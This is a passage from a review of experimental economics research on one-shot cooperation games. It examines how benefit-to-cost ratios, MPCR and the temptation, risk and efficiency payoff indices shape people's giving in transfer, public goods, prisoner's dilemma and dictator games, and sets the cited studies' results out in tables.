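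Across all ten games, people gave an average of about 2 tokens more, or 8 per cent of the endowment, when the other players were people than when they were computers. The difference was no larger when giving cost less or did more good. If this difference measures concern for others, that concern makes people give a little more in every game but does not explain why contributions change with the return.

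That conclusion is too strong for an experiment with 53 people and imprecise estimates of the differences between games. It also assumes that whatever makes people give to computers has nothing to do with generosity. *Kindly Confused?* (Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues, 2021) found in two studies that "social" variables predict how much people cooperate with computers. The instructions in Cotten and colleagues' experiment also described what the virtual players would "earn" from each token. Someone used to giving more when it helps more might apply the same rule here without considering whether anyone benefits. Subtracting that person's contributions to computers would remove a social motive along with the mistakes.

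Participants' later answers suggest that ignorance was only part of the reason. Offered a $1.50 reward, 40 of the 53 correctly said that contributing nothing would have earned them the most, yet people had given computers about three-quarters as much as they gave other people. Some may have worked out the answer only when asked, so Cotten and colleagues believe that more than a quarter were confused.

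If people use the numbers as cues, they should respond less when they see only one return. Participants in Struwe and colleagues' experiment saw only one, and contributions did not rise.

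## Do people who decide once give more at a higher ratio?

Participants in Capraro, Jordan and Rand's transfer game each saw one return and decided once, as in Struwe and colleagues' experiment. But those who saw a higher return did give more.

Selfish players' mistakes and warm glow can't explain this, because a higher multiplier k doesn't make giving cheaper. Participants also couldn't compare returns, unlike the students who saw ten games on one handout.

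### One decision about ten cents

Capraro and colleagues recruited US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online labour market, and paid them 35 cents for taking part. They gave each member of a pair ten cents and randomly assigned each participant to a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10. Before deciding, participants answered questions about the payoffs. The researchers excluded the 140 people, almost a third, who got any of these questions wrong. That left 308, or about 60 at each ratio.

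Overall, 22.4 per cent of participants gave nothing, 19.2 per cent gave half and 52.3 per cent gave everything. Contributions peaked at these three amounts at every ratio. Capraro and colleagues used logistic regressions to estimate how the odds of each choice changed with the ratio. The table converts their coefficients into the approximate share of participants making each choice at the lowest and highest ratios.

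| Amount given | All ratios | Implied at b/c = 2 | Implied at b/c = 10 | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.4% | 29% | 12% | −0.130 | 0.019 |
| Half | 19.2% | 22% | 15% | −0.056 | 0.302 |
| Everything | 52.3% | 45% | 66% | 0.106 | 0.010 |

The average gift, out of ten cents, rose by 0.239 cents for each one-unit increase in b/c, or by 19 percentage points between ratios of 2 and 10. The slope was slightly steeper, at 0.283, among people who gave either nothing or everything.

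The threshold theory predicts this shift from giving nothing to giving everything, but not the quarter of participants who gave something in between. It can explain how many gave everything at the lowest ratio only if about 45 per cent of participants had a welfare weight of at least 0.5, far above the average of about 0.1 among Goeree and colleagues' students. The small stakes might explain part of the gap, as might participants' expectations about their partner, which the experiment did not measure.

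The size of the response is uncertain. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the slope runs from roughly 0.08 to 0.40, so the true rise between ratios of 2 and 10 could be anywhere from about 7 to 32 percentage points. A sample of 308 can also give misleading results. In the same regressions, women gave 11 percentage points less than men, with a p-value of 0.022. But *Women are slightly more cooperative than men* (Capraro, 2018) pooled 31 one-shot studies by the same research group, with multipliers from 1.1 to 10 and 7,322 participants, and found that women cooperated 49.7 per cent of the time and men 45.2 per cent. The p-value for the response to the ratio, 0.003, is stronger evidence than 0.022, but it still comes from one experiment.

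### People who give half

Neither fixed welfare weights nor random mistakes can explain why a fifth of participants gave exactly half. Capraro and colleagues suggest that these people applied a rule of thumb. One rule is to split money equally because equal splits are fair. Another is to match the partner's gift, and someone who doesn't know what that gift will be may choose the midpoint of the scale. Neither rule depends on k, so people who use them should give half at every ratio.

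After the games, participants wrote down why they had made their decision. Two research assistants who did not know the hypotheses sorted the half-givers' answers into eight categories.

| Reason for giving half | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| It was fair | 24% |
| Unsure what the partner would do, so hedged | 22% |
| A compromise between selfishness and generosity | 16% |
| Expected the partner to do the same | 15% |
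| Restated the choice without explaining it | 13% |
| Didn't want to be greedy | 6% |
| Intuition or gut feeling | 3% |
| Best for everyone | 2% |

Only about 59 people gave half, so the largest category has about 14 people. People may also give a reason afterwards that played no part in their decision. Even so, almost nobody claimed that giving half was best for the pair. It isn't, because at a ratio of 10, two players who both give half finish with 55 cents each, compared with a dollar each if both give everything.

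Capraro and colleagues treat the appeal to fairness as a mistake, because giving half does not generally make earnings equal. At a ratio of 4, a player who gives half to a partner who gives nothing ends up with 5 cents, while the partner has 30. If both give half, each has 25 cents, so a player who expects the partner to give half is right that half is the fair amount. In that case, the rule of thumb is the expectation that the partner will give half, since any other pair of equal gifts would also make earnings equal.

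Some half-givers may not have needed a rule of thumb. In Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion, a player who is unsure what the partner will give matches a percentile of the partner's possible gifts, and that percentile rises with the ratio. Suppose a player's guilt and envy parameters are both 0.6, and the player correctly expects 22 per cent of people to give nothing, 19 per cent to give half and 52 per cent to give everything. The best gift is then the 29th percentile at a ratio of 3, the 33rd at 4 and the 36th at 5. All three percentiles fall among the people who give half, so the player gives exactly half each time. This would fit the answers about hedging. But the model can't explain how the peak at half arises, because the player must already expect many others to give half. A habit of looking to the midpoint could supply that expectation.

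The evidence that the ratio doesn't affect how many people give half is weaker than the evidence that it affects how many give nothing or everything. The estimated share giving half fell by about 7 percentage points between the lowest and highest ratios. This fall was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval includes falls of more than half. Some of the people who gave everything at higher ratios may therefore have given half, rather than nothing, at lower ones.

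Capraro and colleagues point out that people who gave nothing or everything may also have been following rules of thumb. Someone who always gives everything makes the same choice as someone who thinks it over and cares about the total payoff. The experiment could detect rules of thumb only among people who gave half, because giving half is hard to explain in other ways.

### Giving when the partner has no choice

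Participants then played a dictator game without learning what their first partner had done. Each had ten cents and could give any part of it to a new partner, who had no money and no say in the division. The experimenters did not multiply the gift.

People who gave more in the transfer game also gave more in the dictator game (correlation 0.56), by about half a cent for each extra cent given in the transfer game. Almost everyone who gave in the dictator game had also given in the transfer game, but many people gave only in the transfer game. Capraro and colleagues conclude that a common motive, such as a dislike of inequality, leads people to give in both games, and that other motives, such as concern for efficiency or for what the partner does, also lead them to give in the transfer game.

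Thresholds would also produce this pattern. An unmultiplied gift has a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1, and someone willing to give at that ratio should be willing to give at any higher one. However, the dictator game always came second, so some participants may have repeated their earlier choice to be consistent. That would create a correlation even without a common motive.

### Thresholds or changing probabilities

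About one person in five may have a threshold between ratios of 2 and 10, or everyone's chance of giving everything may rise from 45 per cent at a ratio of 2 to 66 per cent at a ratio of 10. The results would look the same either way, because each participant made only one choice.

The two possibilities would lead to different behaviour if the same people chose repeatedly. Someone with a threshold would make the same choice each time they faced a ratio of 2. Someone with a 45 per cent chance of giving everything, whose choices were independent, would choose differently in two such decisions about half the time. Capraro and colleagues doubt that simply repeating the decision would show which possibility is right, because people's earlier choices influence their later ones. A person who wants to appear consistent could seem to have a fixed threshold, or seem not to respond to the ratio at all.

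The between-subjects design also cannot show whether some people would give less at a higher ratio. The threshold theory predicts that nobody would, but a rise of 21 percentage points in full giving could equally result from 30 per cent of people switching to full giving and 9 per cent switching away from it.

### Twelve returns in groups of three

The lowest ratio Capraro and colleagues tested was 2, so they could not observe what happens when cooperation barely pays. Van den Berg and colleagues included lower ratios in a public goods game played in groups of three. They recruited 648 MTurk participants, 54 at each of twelve MPCRs from 0.367 to 0.833. Participants passed a quiz and played two practice rounds, then ten real ones. In each real round, they received 5 points, worth 10 cents, and had 20 seconds to decide how much to contribute (35 in the first two rounds). They then saw what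 the other two had contributed.

The instructions told participants they would have new partners every round. But each session had only 18 people, and over ten rounds a participant would need 20 different partners to avoid meeting anyone twice. The first round is therefore the closest to a single decision. Even then, participants knew more rounds would follow, and Struwe and colleagues argue that this could affect what they did in the first round.

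In the first round, average contributions were 38 per cent of the endowment at the lowest MPCR and 68 per cent at the highest. Most of the increase occurred at low returns. In the smooth curve that Van den Berg and colleagues fitted to the contributions, 80 per cent of the response occurred below an MPCR of 0.57 and 90 per cent below 0.63. The table converts these MPCRs to benefit-to-cost ratios and gives the welfare weight of a player whose threshold is at each ratio.

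| Point on the first-round curve | MPCR | b/c | Welfare weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest return | 0.367 | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| 80% of the response complete | 0.57 | 2.7 | 0.38 |
| 90% of the response complete | 0.63 | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Highest return | 0.833 | 10 | 0.10 |

Over all ten rounds, the curve had nearly the same shape, with the 80 and 90 per cent points at MPCRs of 0.58 and 0.64. Between MPCRs of 0.35 and 0.55, each increase of 0.02 raised contributions by 4 to 12 per cent of their previous level. Above 0.7, the same increase raised them by less than 1 per cent. Contributions levelled off at about 63 per cent of the endowment, which means that many people still held money back when the others gained ten times what the contributor lost.

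The effect of the return grew over the rounds. By the tenth round, contributions had fallen from 38 to 17 per cent at the lowest return but only from 68 to 61 per cent at the highest, widening the gap from 30 percentage points to 44. An average over all rounds therefore overstates how strongly people respond to the return before they have seen what others do.

Converting MPCRs to b/c matters when choosing returns for a new experiment. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2023), in *No response to changes in marginal incentives in one-shot public good experiments*, chose MPCRs of 0.4 and 0.8 partly because van den Berg and colleagues' results suggested that behaviour would differ a lot between them. But an MPCR of 0.4 in groups of four gives a ratio of 2, the same as an MPCR of 0.5 in groups of three. If the first-round curve becomes steadily flatter, at least half of the 30-point response occurs below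 that ratio, leaving a rise of at most about 15 points for ratios of 2 and above.

### Inattentive participants

Both experiments used MTurk, where some people may click through without thinking about the payoffs. Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson (2021), in *The Experimenters' Dilemma*, gave 548 MTurk participants two games in which one option was better for both the player and total earnings. All had passed a comprehension check, yet 37 per cent chose the worse option at least once. Gupta and colleagues estimate that 60 per cent of MTurk participants chose without regard to the payoffs, compared with 14 per cent of students in a laboratory and 19 per cent of people on Prolific, another online platform.

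People who ignore the payoffs behave the same at every return, so inattention can't produce a response to the return. It would make the measured response smaller than the response among people who pay attention. It could also explain why contributions level off well below the full endowment, since people who choose at random give half on average.

Van den Berg and colleagues' results limit how many participants can have been inattentive. If 60 per cent had chosen at random, average contributions could not have fallen below 30 per cent, but they were 17 per cent in the tenth round at the lowest return. At most about a third of participants can therefore have chosen at random in that round. If a third also did so in the first round, the others contributed about 77 per cent at the highest return, still well short of everything. But participants may have been less attentive in the first round,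 before they had got used to the game.

Van den Berg and colleagues also warn that laboratory participants, who usually contribute less than people on MTurk, might keep responding at higher returns.

### Does the response level off?

Capraro and colleagues found no sign that the response levels off between ratios of 2 and 10. A squared term in their regression for the average gift was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). But in van den Berg and colleagues' first round, contributions rose by only about 3 points between ratios of 3.4 and 10, whereas the straight line fitted to the transfer game implies a rise of 16 points over the same range.

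The two results still disagree when plotted against the MPCR. The transfer game's straight line becomes a curve that steepens as the MPCR rises, while van den Berg and colleagues' curve flattens on either axis.

Chance may explain much of the difference. With about 60 people at each ratio, most of them giving nothing or everything, each average in the transfer game has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Only one of the five ratios was above 5, so the experiment had little power to detect a curve. The first round in groups of three, where 54 people faced each return, also had little power to detect one. The two experiments are compatible over the whole range from 2 to 10. The estimated rise is 19 points in the transfer game, with a wide margin of error, and up to 15 points in the groups of three.

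The MPCR at which contributions level off depends on group size. *Dilemma of Dilemmas* found that pairs who played repeatedly cooperated 35 per cent of the time at an MPCR of 0.6 and 63 per cent at 0.8, though the comparison involved only about 35 pairs and was barely significant. A levelling-off near 0.6 in groups of three therefore need not apply to pairs. Weimann and colleagues compared earlier repeated experiments with groups of ten. Contributions were about 30 per cent at an MPCR of 0.3 and 54 per cent at 0.375, but doubling the MPCR from there had no significant effect.

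These results make more sense in terms of b/c. In pairs, raising the MPCR from 0.6 to 0.8 raises the ratio from 1.5 to 4, and most of the response in groups of three also occurs between those ratios. In groups of ten, an MPCR of 0.375 already gives a ratio of 5.4. Weimann and colleagues' MPCR distance (m − 1/n) fits about equally well. The response is mostly complete at a distance of 0.24 to 0.30 in groups of three, and by 0.275 in groups of ten. The transfer game is harder to reconcile with the distance, which is already 0.30 at a ratio of 4, because the fitted line implies that giving rises by another 14 points between ratios of 4 and 10.

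The two games also differ in that a higher ratio makes giving cheaper only in the public goods game. In groups of three, raising the MPCR from 0.57 to 0.833 cuts the giver's net cost per unit from 0.43 to 0.17, but raises the total benefit to the others only from 1.14 to 1.67. If people who decide once attend more to others' gains than to their own losses, giving should level off in the public goods game but keep rising in the transfer game. This can be only part of the explanation, because four-fifths of the increase in giving occurs below an MPCR of 0.57, while the benefit to the others rises more above it. The students in Goeree and colleagues' study also responded about as strongly to a lower cost as to a higher benefit, although they could see both varying on the same sheet.

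## Which payoffs drive cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma?

The four payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma are T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. In the transfer game, a higher multiplier changes several differences between these payoffs at once, so the rise in giving that Capraro and colleagues found doesn't show which difference people respond to. Other experiments change the payoffs separately.

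### What changes with the benefit-to-cost ratio

Suppose cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b. Measured from what players earn if both defect, the payoffs are T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Then

- the gain from defecting on a cooperator, T − R, is c;
- the loss from cooperating with a defector, P − S, is also c;
- the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, R − P, is b − c.

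At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, the gain from mutual cooperation, the temptation to defect and the risk of cooperating are all equal. At a ratio of 10, the gain is nine times as large as each of the other two. People who cooperate more at the higher ratio may be responding to what the pair can gain, or to how small the temptation and the risk are relative to that gain.

In 1967 the psychologist Anatol Rapoport proposed an index that combines all four payoffs, now known as the K-index:

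K = (R − P) / (T − S)

With the payoffs above, K equals (b − c)/(b + c). It rises from 0.33 when b/c is 2 to 0.82 when b/c is 10, and more than half of this rise occurs between 2 and 4. If cooperation increased in proportion to K, it would level off as b/c increased. But games with the same K can differ in temptation and risk, and *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which cooperation rates differed between such games.

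Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, a meta-analysis of 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants, used a separate index for each incentive:

- temptation = (T − R)/T
- risk = (P − S)/P
- efficiency = (R − P)/R

In the transfer game with ten cents each, raising the multiplier from 2 to 10 lowers temptation from 0.33 to 0.09 and raises efficiency from 0.5 to 0.9. Risk stays at 1, because a player who gives everything to a defector always ends up with nothing. The indices also depend on how much money players start with, so paying everyone an extra dollar whatever they choose would change all three, even though the differences between payoffs would stay the same.

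### A higher payoff from mutual cooperation

In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, 348 students in California each made one choice, with T = $7, P = $2 and S = $1. The payoff from mutual cooperation, x, was $3, $4, $5 or $6, depending on the session. Afterwards, participants could earn $3 by guessing what percentage of people in their session had cooperated. Another 199 people read the instructions and guessed without playing.

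| x | K-index | Temptation | Efficiency | Cooperated | Players' average guess | Non-players' average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 23% | 32% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 34% | 43% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 51% | 48% | 56% |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 60% | 58% | 63% |

Cooperation rose by about 12 percentage points for each extra dollar. Each participant saw only one game, so nobody could have been reacting to a contrast between games. The response was also stronger than in the transfer game, where the average gift rose by about 39 points per unit of K. Here, cooperation rose by 37 points over the full range of x while K rose by 0.5, which is 74 points per unit.

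Charness and colleagues attribute the increase to the social surplus, meaning what the pair gains by cooperating. However, mutual cooperation does not maximise the pair's total at x = 3, as the welfare-weight calculation for this game showed, and at x = 4 it only ties with one-sided cooperation. It gives the highest total only at 5 and 6 dollars, and the rise in cooperation between those two, from 51 to 60 per cent, could be due to chance.

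A higher x also reduces the temptation to defect by the same amount that it increases the gain from mutual cooperation. In *When is the Risk of Cooperation Worth Taking?*, Engel and Zhurakhovska (2016) varied P instead and found less cooperation when mutual defection paid more. Changing P affects both risk and efficiency, so this result cannot separate their effects either.

### The evidence that risk matters

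Mengel's data include 73 games that were one-shot or had partners who changed between rounds. Mengel found that risk best explained differences in cooperation in these games, whereas temptation best explained them in finitely repeated games. Cooperation was about 2.6 percentage points lower for each increase of 0.1 in the risk index, and temptation had no effect once the regression included the other two indices. Mengel concluded that making cooperation less risky is a more promising policy than making defection less tempting.

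But some of those games were not standard prisoner's dilemmas. In a few, a player facing a defector earned as much by cooperating as by defecting. In many others, a cooperator and a defector together earned at least as much as two cooperators. When Gächter and colleagues repeated the regression on the 36 games that remained without these, the estimated effect of a 0.1 increase in risk shrank to less than half a percentage point.

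With so few games, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 2, which includes Mengel's original estimate. The reanalysis therefore weakens the evidence that risk matters in standard prisoner's dilemmas but doesn't rule out an effect. The games also came from different laboratories with different instructions, so differences in cooperation may have had causes other than the payoffs.

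### Eight games that separate the indices

Gächter and colleagues therefore designed eight games that combine high and low values of each index. R is always 500 tokens. In the within-subjects study, 159 students and 121 MTurk participants played all eight games and learned the results only at the end. In the between-subjects study, about 1,600 MTurk participants each played one game, roughly 200 per game. The last three columns show the percentage who cooperated.

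| T | P | S | Temptation | Risk | Efficiency | Students, eight games | MTurk, eight games | MTurk, one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 90 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 49 | 59 | 61 |
| 600 | 200 | 20 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 45 | 60 | 64 |
| 800 | 200 | 90 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 36 | 47 | 59 |
| 800 | 200 | 20 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 38 | 40 | 53 |
| 600 | 400 | 180 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 38 | 50 | 47 |
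| 600 | 400 | 40 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 33 | 48 | 50 |
| 800 | 400 | 180 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 28 | 45 | 56 |
| 800 | 400 | 40 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 28 | 42 | 53 |

Averaging over the games gives the effect of each index in percentage points.

| Change in the index | Students, eight games | MTurk, eight games | MTurk, one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation from 0.17 to 0.38 | −9 | −11 | 0 |
| Risk from 0.55 to 0.90 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
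| Efficiency from 0.20 to 0.60 | +10 | +5 | +8 |

In regressions on individual choices, efficiency had a significant effect in all three samples. Temptation had a significant effect only among people who played all eight games, and risk had no significant effect in any sample. An earlier version of this research, *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Gaechter, Lee and Sefton, 2020), concluded that temptation has the largest effect and that efficiency matters little.

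Gächter and colleagues suggest that temptation mattered only in the within-subjects study because people notice a number more when it changes. Seeing T switch between 600 and 800 reminds participants of what defecting would earn, while those who see only 800 have nothing to compare it with. Participants may also have thought that the researchers expected them to react to the changes. A 2001 experiment by Ahn and colleagues fits this account, since its participants played several games in turn and temptation affected them more than risk did.

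The between-subjects study may understate how people respond to payoffs. The options were labelled A and B, in random order, and participants were 31 percentage points less likely to cooperate when cooperating was option B. At least 31 per cent must therefore have chosen A whether it meant cooperating or defecting. If those people ignored the payoffs, the 8-point effect of efficiency was at least 11 points among everyone else. The same adjustment barely changes the effect of temptation, which was almost zero.

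The effect of efficiency also varied with temptation in some samples. In the between-subjects study, higher efficiency raised cooperation by 14 points when temptation was low, but by only 0 to 3 points when it was high. This difference is about two and a half times its standard error. A similar difference appears among the MTurk participants who played all eight games, but not among the students. A larger gain from mutual cooperation may therefore barely increase cooperation among some people if defecting on a cooperator pays much more.

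### Why efficiency has the more consistent effect

Despite their names, the indices don't each isolate a single motive. The experimenters raised efficiency by lowering P from 400 to 200, and they halved S to keep the risk index constant. These changes increased what the pair could gain by cooperating, but they also halved P − S, the loss from cooperating with a defector.

In a more extreme example from an earlier test with 62 students, lowering P from £8 to 20 pence raised cooperation from 44 to 77 per cent. The other payoffs stayed at T = £12, R = £10.80 and S = 0. The risk index was 1 in both games, but the loss from cooperating with a defector fell from £8 to 20 pence.

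A smaller loss is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the experimenters also changed that loss by varying S alone, which had little effect. Concern for the partner's earnings could explain why S mattered so little. A lower S makes it more costly to cooperate with a defector, but also more harmful to defect on a cooperator. So when S is lower, someone who cares about their partner has less reason to cooperate if they expect defection, but more reason if they expect cooperation.

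For a player with a fixed welfare weight, the effects of temptation and risk depend on what the player expects in this way, while higher efficiency lowers the weight needed in either case. If the player thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the average weight needed to make cooperating worthwhile changes as follows:

- higher temptation raises it from 0.47 to 0.59;
- higher risk raises it from 0.50 to 0.56;
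- higher efficiency lowers it from 0.70 to 0.36.

The theory thus predicts a large effect of efficiency, a smaller effect of temptation and a very small effect of risk. It fits the levels of cooperation less well. In each of the eight games, such a player needs a weight of at least 0.26 to cooperate. That is well above the average of about 0.1 that Goeree and colleagues estimated, yet between 28 and 64 per cent of participants cooperated.

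Gächter and colleagues point out that other motives also favour cooperation when efficiency is higher. Someone who dislikes inequality prefers the two equal outcomes, and mutual cooperation becomes more attractive relative to mutual defection as R − P grows. A conditional cooperator will cooperate more if they expect the larger gain to persuade their partner to cooperate. They suggest that risk matters only to people who expect defection, most of whom want to defect anyway.

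### How much of the effect passes through beliefs

Participants in these studies also stated how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate. To estimate how much of an index's effect on cooperation passes through these beliefs, Gächter and colleagues multiplied the index's effect on beliefs by the effect of beliefs on cooperation. Among students, raising efficiency by 0.1 raised the stated probability by 1.55 percentage points, and each additional point of stated probability was associated with 0.58 points more cooperation. The product is 0.90 points, or 37 per cent of efficiency's total effect on cooperation of 2.45 points.

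The corresponding share was 23 per cent for MTurk participants who played all eight games and 15 per cent for those who played only one. For temptation, the shares in the within-subjects study were 21 per cent among students and 15 per cent on MTurk. Most of the payoffs' effect therefore seems to be direct.

The same calculation gives a very different result for the experiment by Charness and colleagues. An extra dollar from mutual cooperation raised players' guesses by 7.6 points, and each of those points was associated with 0.9 points more cooperation, so beliefs account for about 6.8 points of cooperation per dollar. With beliefs held constant, the extra dollar accounted for only 3 points, so beliefs would account for about 70 per cent of the total effect.

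This method assumes that beliefs influence choices and not the reverse, and that nothing else influences both. In Charness and colleagues' experiment, players guessed only after choosing, and cooperators' guesses were 18 to 34 points higher than defectors'. If people assume that others are like them, or want to justify what they did, the 70 per cent figure is too high. But players' own choices can't fully explain why guesses rose between x = 3 and x = 6, because non-players' guesses also rose, by 17 points compared with 25 for players.

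The 15 per cent from the between-subjects study may be too low. Its participants thought their partner 55 points less likely to cooperate when cooperating was option B, so their answers were a poor measure of how they expected people to respond to the payoffs.

### Inconsistent choices

The within-subjects study can also show whether each person responds consistently. Someone who cooperates at low efficiency should also cooperate when efficiency is higher and temptation and risk are the same. Each participant faced four such comparisons, and 30 per cent of students and 36 per cent of MTurk participants cooperated at low efficiency but defected at high efficiency at least once. The figures for inconsistent responses to temptation were 31 and 32 per cent, and for risk 37 and 43 per cent.

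About a third of participants made the same choice in all eight games and so could not be inconsistent. Of those who switched, about half were inconsistent at least once over efficiency. For comparison, someone who tossed a coin in every game would be inconsistent at least once about 68 per cent of the time.

Inconsistent choices when risk or temptation changes need not be mistakes, because a player with a fixed concern for the partner could prefer to cooperate in either game of a pair, depending on what they expect the partner to do. But higher efficiency should not make such a player switch to defecting unless they also become more pessimistic about the partner. The 30 to 36 per cent figure is therefore better evidence that many people don't have a fixed threshold, or apply it with much error.

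### Equal and unequal payoffs

Two cooperators earned the same amount in all of these games, so a higher payoff from mutual cooperation raised the total, the lower of the two payoffs and the reward for choosing an equal outcome. Schneider and Shields (2022), in *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, separated these three changes by making the payoffs from mutual cooperation unequal. They used the same T, P and S payoffs as Charness and colleagues. In one game, two cooperators earned $4 each, and in another, one earned $4 and the other $6.

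The three motives make different predictions for the player who earns $4 in both games:

- a player who cares about the total should cooperate more when the partner earns $6;
- a player who cares about whoever earns least should cooperate equally in both games, since the lowest payoff is $4 in each;
- a player who dislikes inequality should cooperate less when the partner earns $6.

The 150 students made all their choices before learning any results. They first chose at the same time as their partner, and then stated what they would do if the partner had already cooperated or defected. In the unequal games, half the students always had the lower payoff and the other half always had the higher one. The table shows the welfare weight needed to make cooperating with a cooperator worthwhile.

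| Group | Own payoff if both cooperate | Partner's payoff | Welfare weight needed | Cooperated, simultaneous choice | Cooperated after partner cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower payoff | 4 | 4 | 1 | 37% | 37% |
| Lower payoff | 4 | 6 | 0.6 | 24% | 35% |
| Higher payoff | 4 | 4 | 1 | 35% | 40% |
| Higher payoff | 6 | 4 | 0.33 | 36% | 57% |
| Higher payoff | 6 | 6 | 0.2 | 51% | 57% |

When both players chose at the same time, students who would earn $4 were 13 percentage points less likely to cooperate if their partner would earn $6. The difference was statistically significant, and only a dislike of inequality predicts it. Schneider and Shields conclude that inequality matters more than the total payoff.

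Their other results support this less clearly. With all payoffs five times as large, cooperation fell by only 3 points in the same comparison, from 31 to 28 per cent. It also barely fell in the original game when students knew that the partner had cooperated. Students who would earn $6 were equally likely to repay cooperation whether the partner would earn $4 or $6, so being ahead did not deter them. Whether they themselves would earn $4 or $6 did matter, but the higher amount also raises the pair's total earnings and makes cooperating cheaper.

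Schneider and Shields also estimated the mixture of types that best fits all the choices: 34 per cent of people were concerned with the lowest payoff, 32 per cent were averse to inequality, 19 per cent were selfish and 16 per cent were concerned with the total payoff. Leaving out the type concerned with the total hardly worsened the fit, but leaving out either of the two largest types worsened it a lot. So people may not care about the total itself, even though they cooperate more when it is higher and payoffs are equal.

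What people care about depends on how their partner behaves. In the game where two cooperators earn $3 each, about 30 per cent of students cooperated after their partner had cooperated, but only 6 per cent did so after their partner had defected. Someone who put a fixed weight on their partner's welfare would have had more reason to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator.

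## Do individuals have thresholds when others' choices do not matter?

A prisoner's dilemma can't reveal a fixed threshold if people care less about a partner who defects. A dictator game avoids this problem because the recipient makes no choice. By varying how much the recipient gains from each unit given, the experimenter can see whether the dictator switches from giving nothing to giving everything, and at what benefit-to-cost ratio.

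### Dictator games with a varying price

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, had 176 economics students each make eight such decisions, and 34 of them made three more. In one decision, a student divided 60 tokens, each worth 1 point if kept and 2 points if given away. The benefit-to-cost ratio is a token's value to the recipient divided by its value to the dictator, so here it was 2. Each point was worth ten cents, and only one decision, chosen at random, counted for payment.

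A selfish student keeps everything at any ratio. A student who wants to equalise earnings passes on a share of tokens equal to 1/(1 + b/c). A student who wants to maximise total earnings passes nothing when the ratio is below 1 and everything when it is above 1. The table compares the last two predictions with the share of tokens that students passed.

| b/c | Equaliser | Total-maximiser | Students' average |
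|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 (34 students) | 80% | 0% | 9% |
| 1/3 | 75% | 0% | 20% |
| 1/2 | 67% | 0% | 21% |
| 1 | 50% | any amount | 23% |
| 2 | 33% | 100% | 31% |
| 3 | 25% | 100% | 32% |
| 4 (34 students) | 20% | 100% | 37% |

Equalisers give fewer tokens when each is worth more to the recipient, because each token closes more of the gap between their payoffs. With 60 tokens, they give 30 at a ratio of 1, which leaves both people with 30 points, and 20 at a ratio of 2, which leaves both with 40.

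Of the 176 students, 23 per cent kept everything in every decision, 14 per cent always equalised earnings and 6 per cent always gave the tokens to whoever gained more from them. Andreoni and Miller assigned everyone else to the nearest type, which brought the shares to 47, 30 and 22 per cent. If all students had followed their type exactly, they would have passed 23 per cent of their tokens at a ratio of 1/3 and 30 per cent at a ratio of 3, close to the actual averages of 20 and 32. The average rises slowly, even though about a fifth of the students respond strongly, because the equalisers pass fewer tokens as the ratio rises.

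This offsetting effect depends on the recipient starting with nothing. In the transfer game both players start with the same amount, so an equaliser wants to match the partner's gift and has no reason to give less when gifts are worth more.

Only the total-maximisers behave as the threshold theory predicts. The 11 students who fit this pattern exactly passed nothing at a ratio of 1/2 and everything at a ratio of 2, so their welfare weights lie between 0.5 and 2. Most students never saw a ratio above 3, so any of them with a weight below 1/3 would have kept everything in all eight decisions. Someone with a weight of 0.1, the average that Goeree and colleagues estimated from public goods games, would therefore look perfectly selfish. Some of the 23 per cent who looked perfectly selfish may have thresholds above the ratios they were offered.

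In Capraro and colleagues' transfer game, about 45 per cent of people gave everything at a ratio of 2. In Andreoni and Miller's dictator game, only 22 per cent of students even approximately maximised the total payoff, although the recipients were poorer, which should have encouraged giving. The participants and stakes also differed between the studies, but the gap suggests that many people who give everything in a transfer game do so partly because they expect something from their partner.

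### Sharp switches and gradual responses

The students who fitted a type only approximately could have had thresholds and made mistakes, or they could have responded gradually. Andreoni and Miller describe them with a utility function that allows for both:

utility = [s × (own earnings)^ρ + (1 − s) × (other's earnings)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here s measures selfishness and ρ measures how willing the person is to let one of the two earn much more than the other. Maximising this utility gives

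tokens passed / tokens kept = C × (b/c)^(ρ/(1 − ρ))

where C is a constant that is smaller for more selfish people. When ρ is close to 1, the exponent is very large, and the person switches abruptly from passing almost nothing to passing almost everything. When ρ is 0, the person passes the same share at every ratio. When ρ is very negative, the exponent approaches −1 and the person equalises earnings. A person with a ρ of 0.5 who passes 20 per cent at a ratio of 1 passes 33 per cent at a ratio of 2 and 50 per cent at a ratio of 4.

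Andreoni and Miller estimated a ρ of 0.67 for the approximate total-maximisers. On the fitted curve, these students pass 4 per cent of their tokens at a ratio of 1/3, 28 per cent at 1 and 78 per cent at 3, which is a steep rise without a jump. However, the estimate pools the whole group, and people who each switch abruptly at a different ratio would together produce the same smooth curve.

Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005, published 2007) avoided this problem in *Individual Preferences for Giving* by collecting enough choices from each person to estimate a separate curve for each. Their 76 students in Berkeley each made 50 decisions by clicking on a graph of the possible payoffs. For each decision, a computer drew the ratio at random, with possible values of 10 or more. Twenty students were perfectly selfish. Only two maximised total earnings, and two equalised individual earnings.

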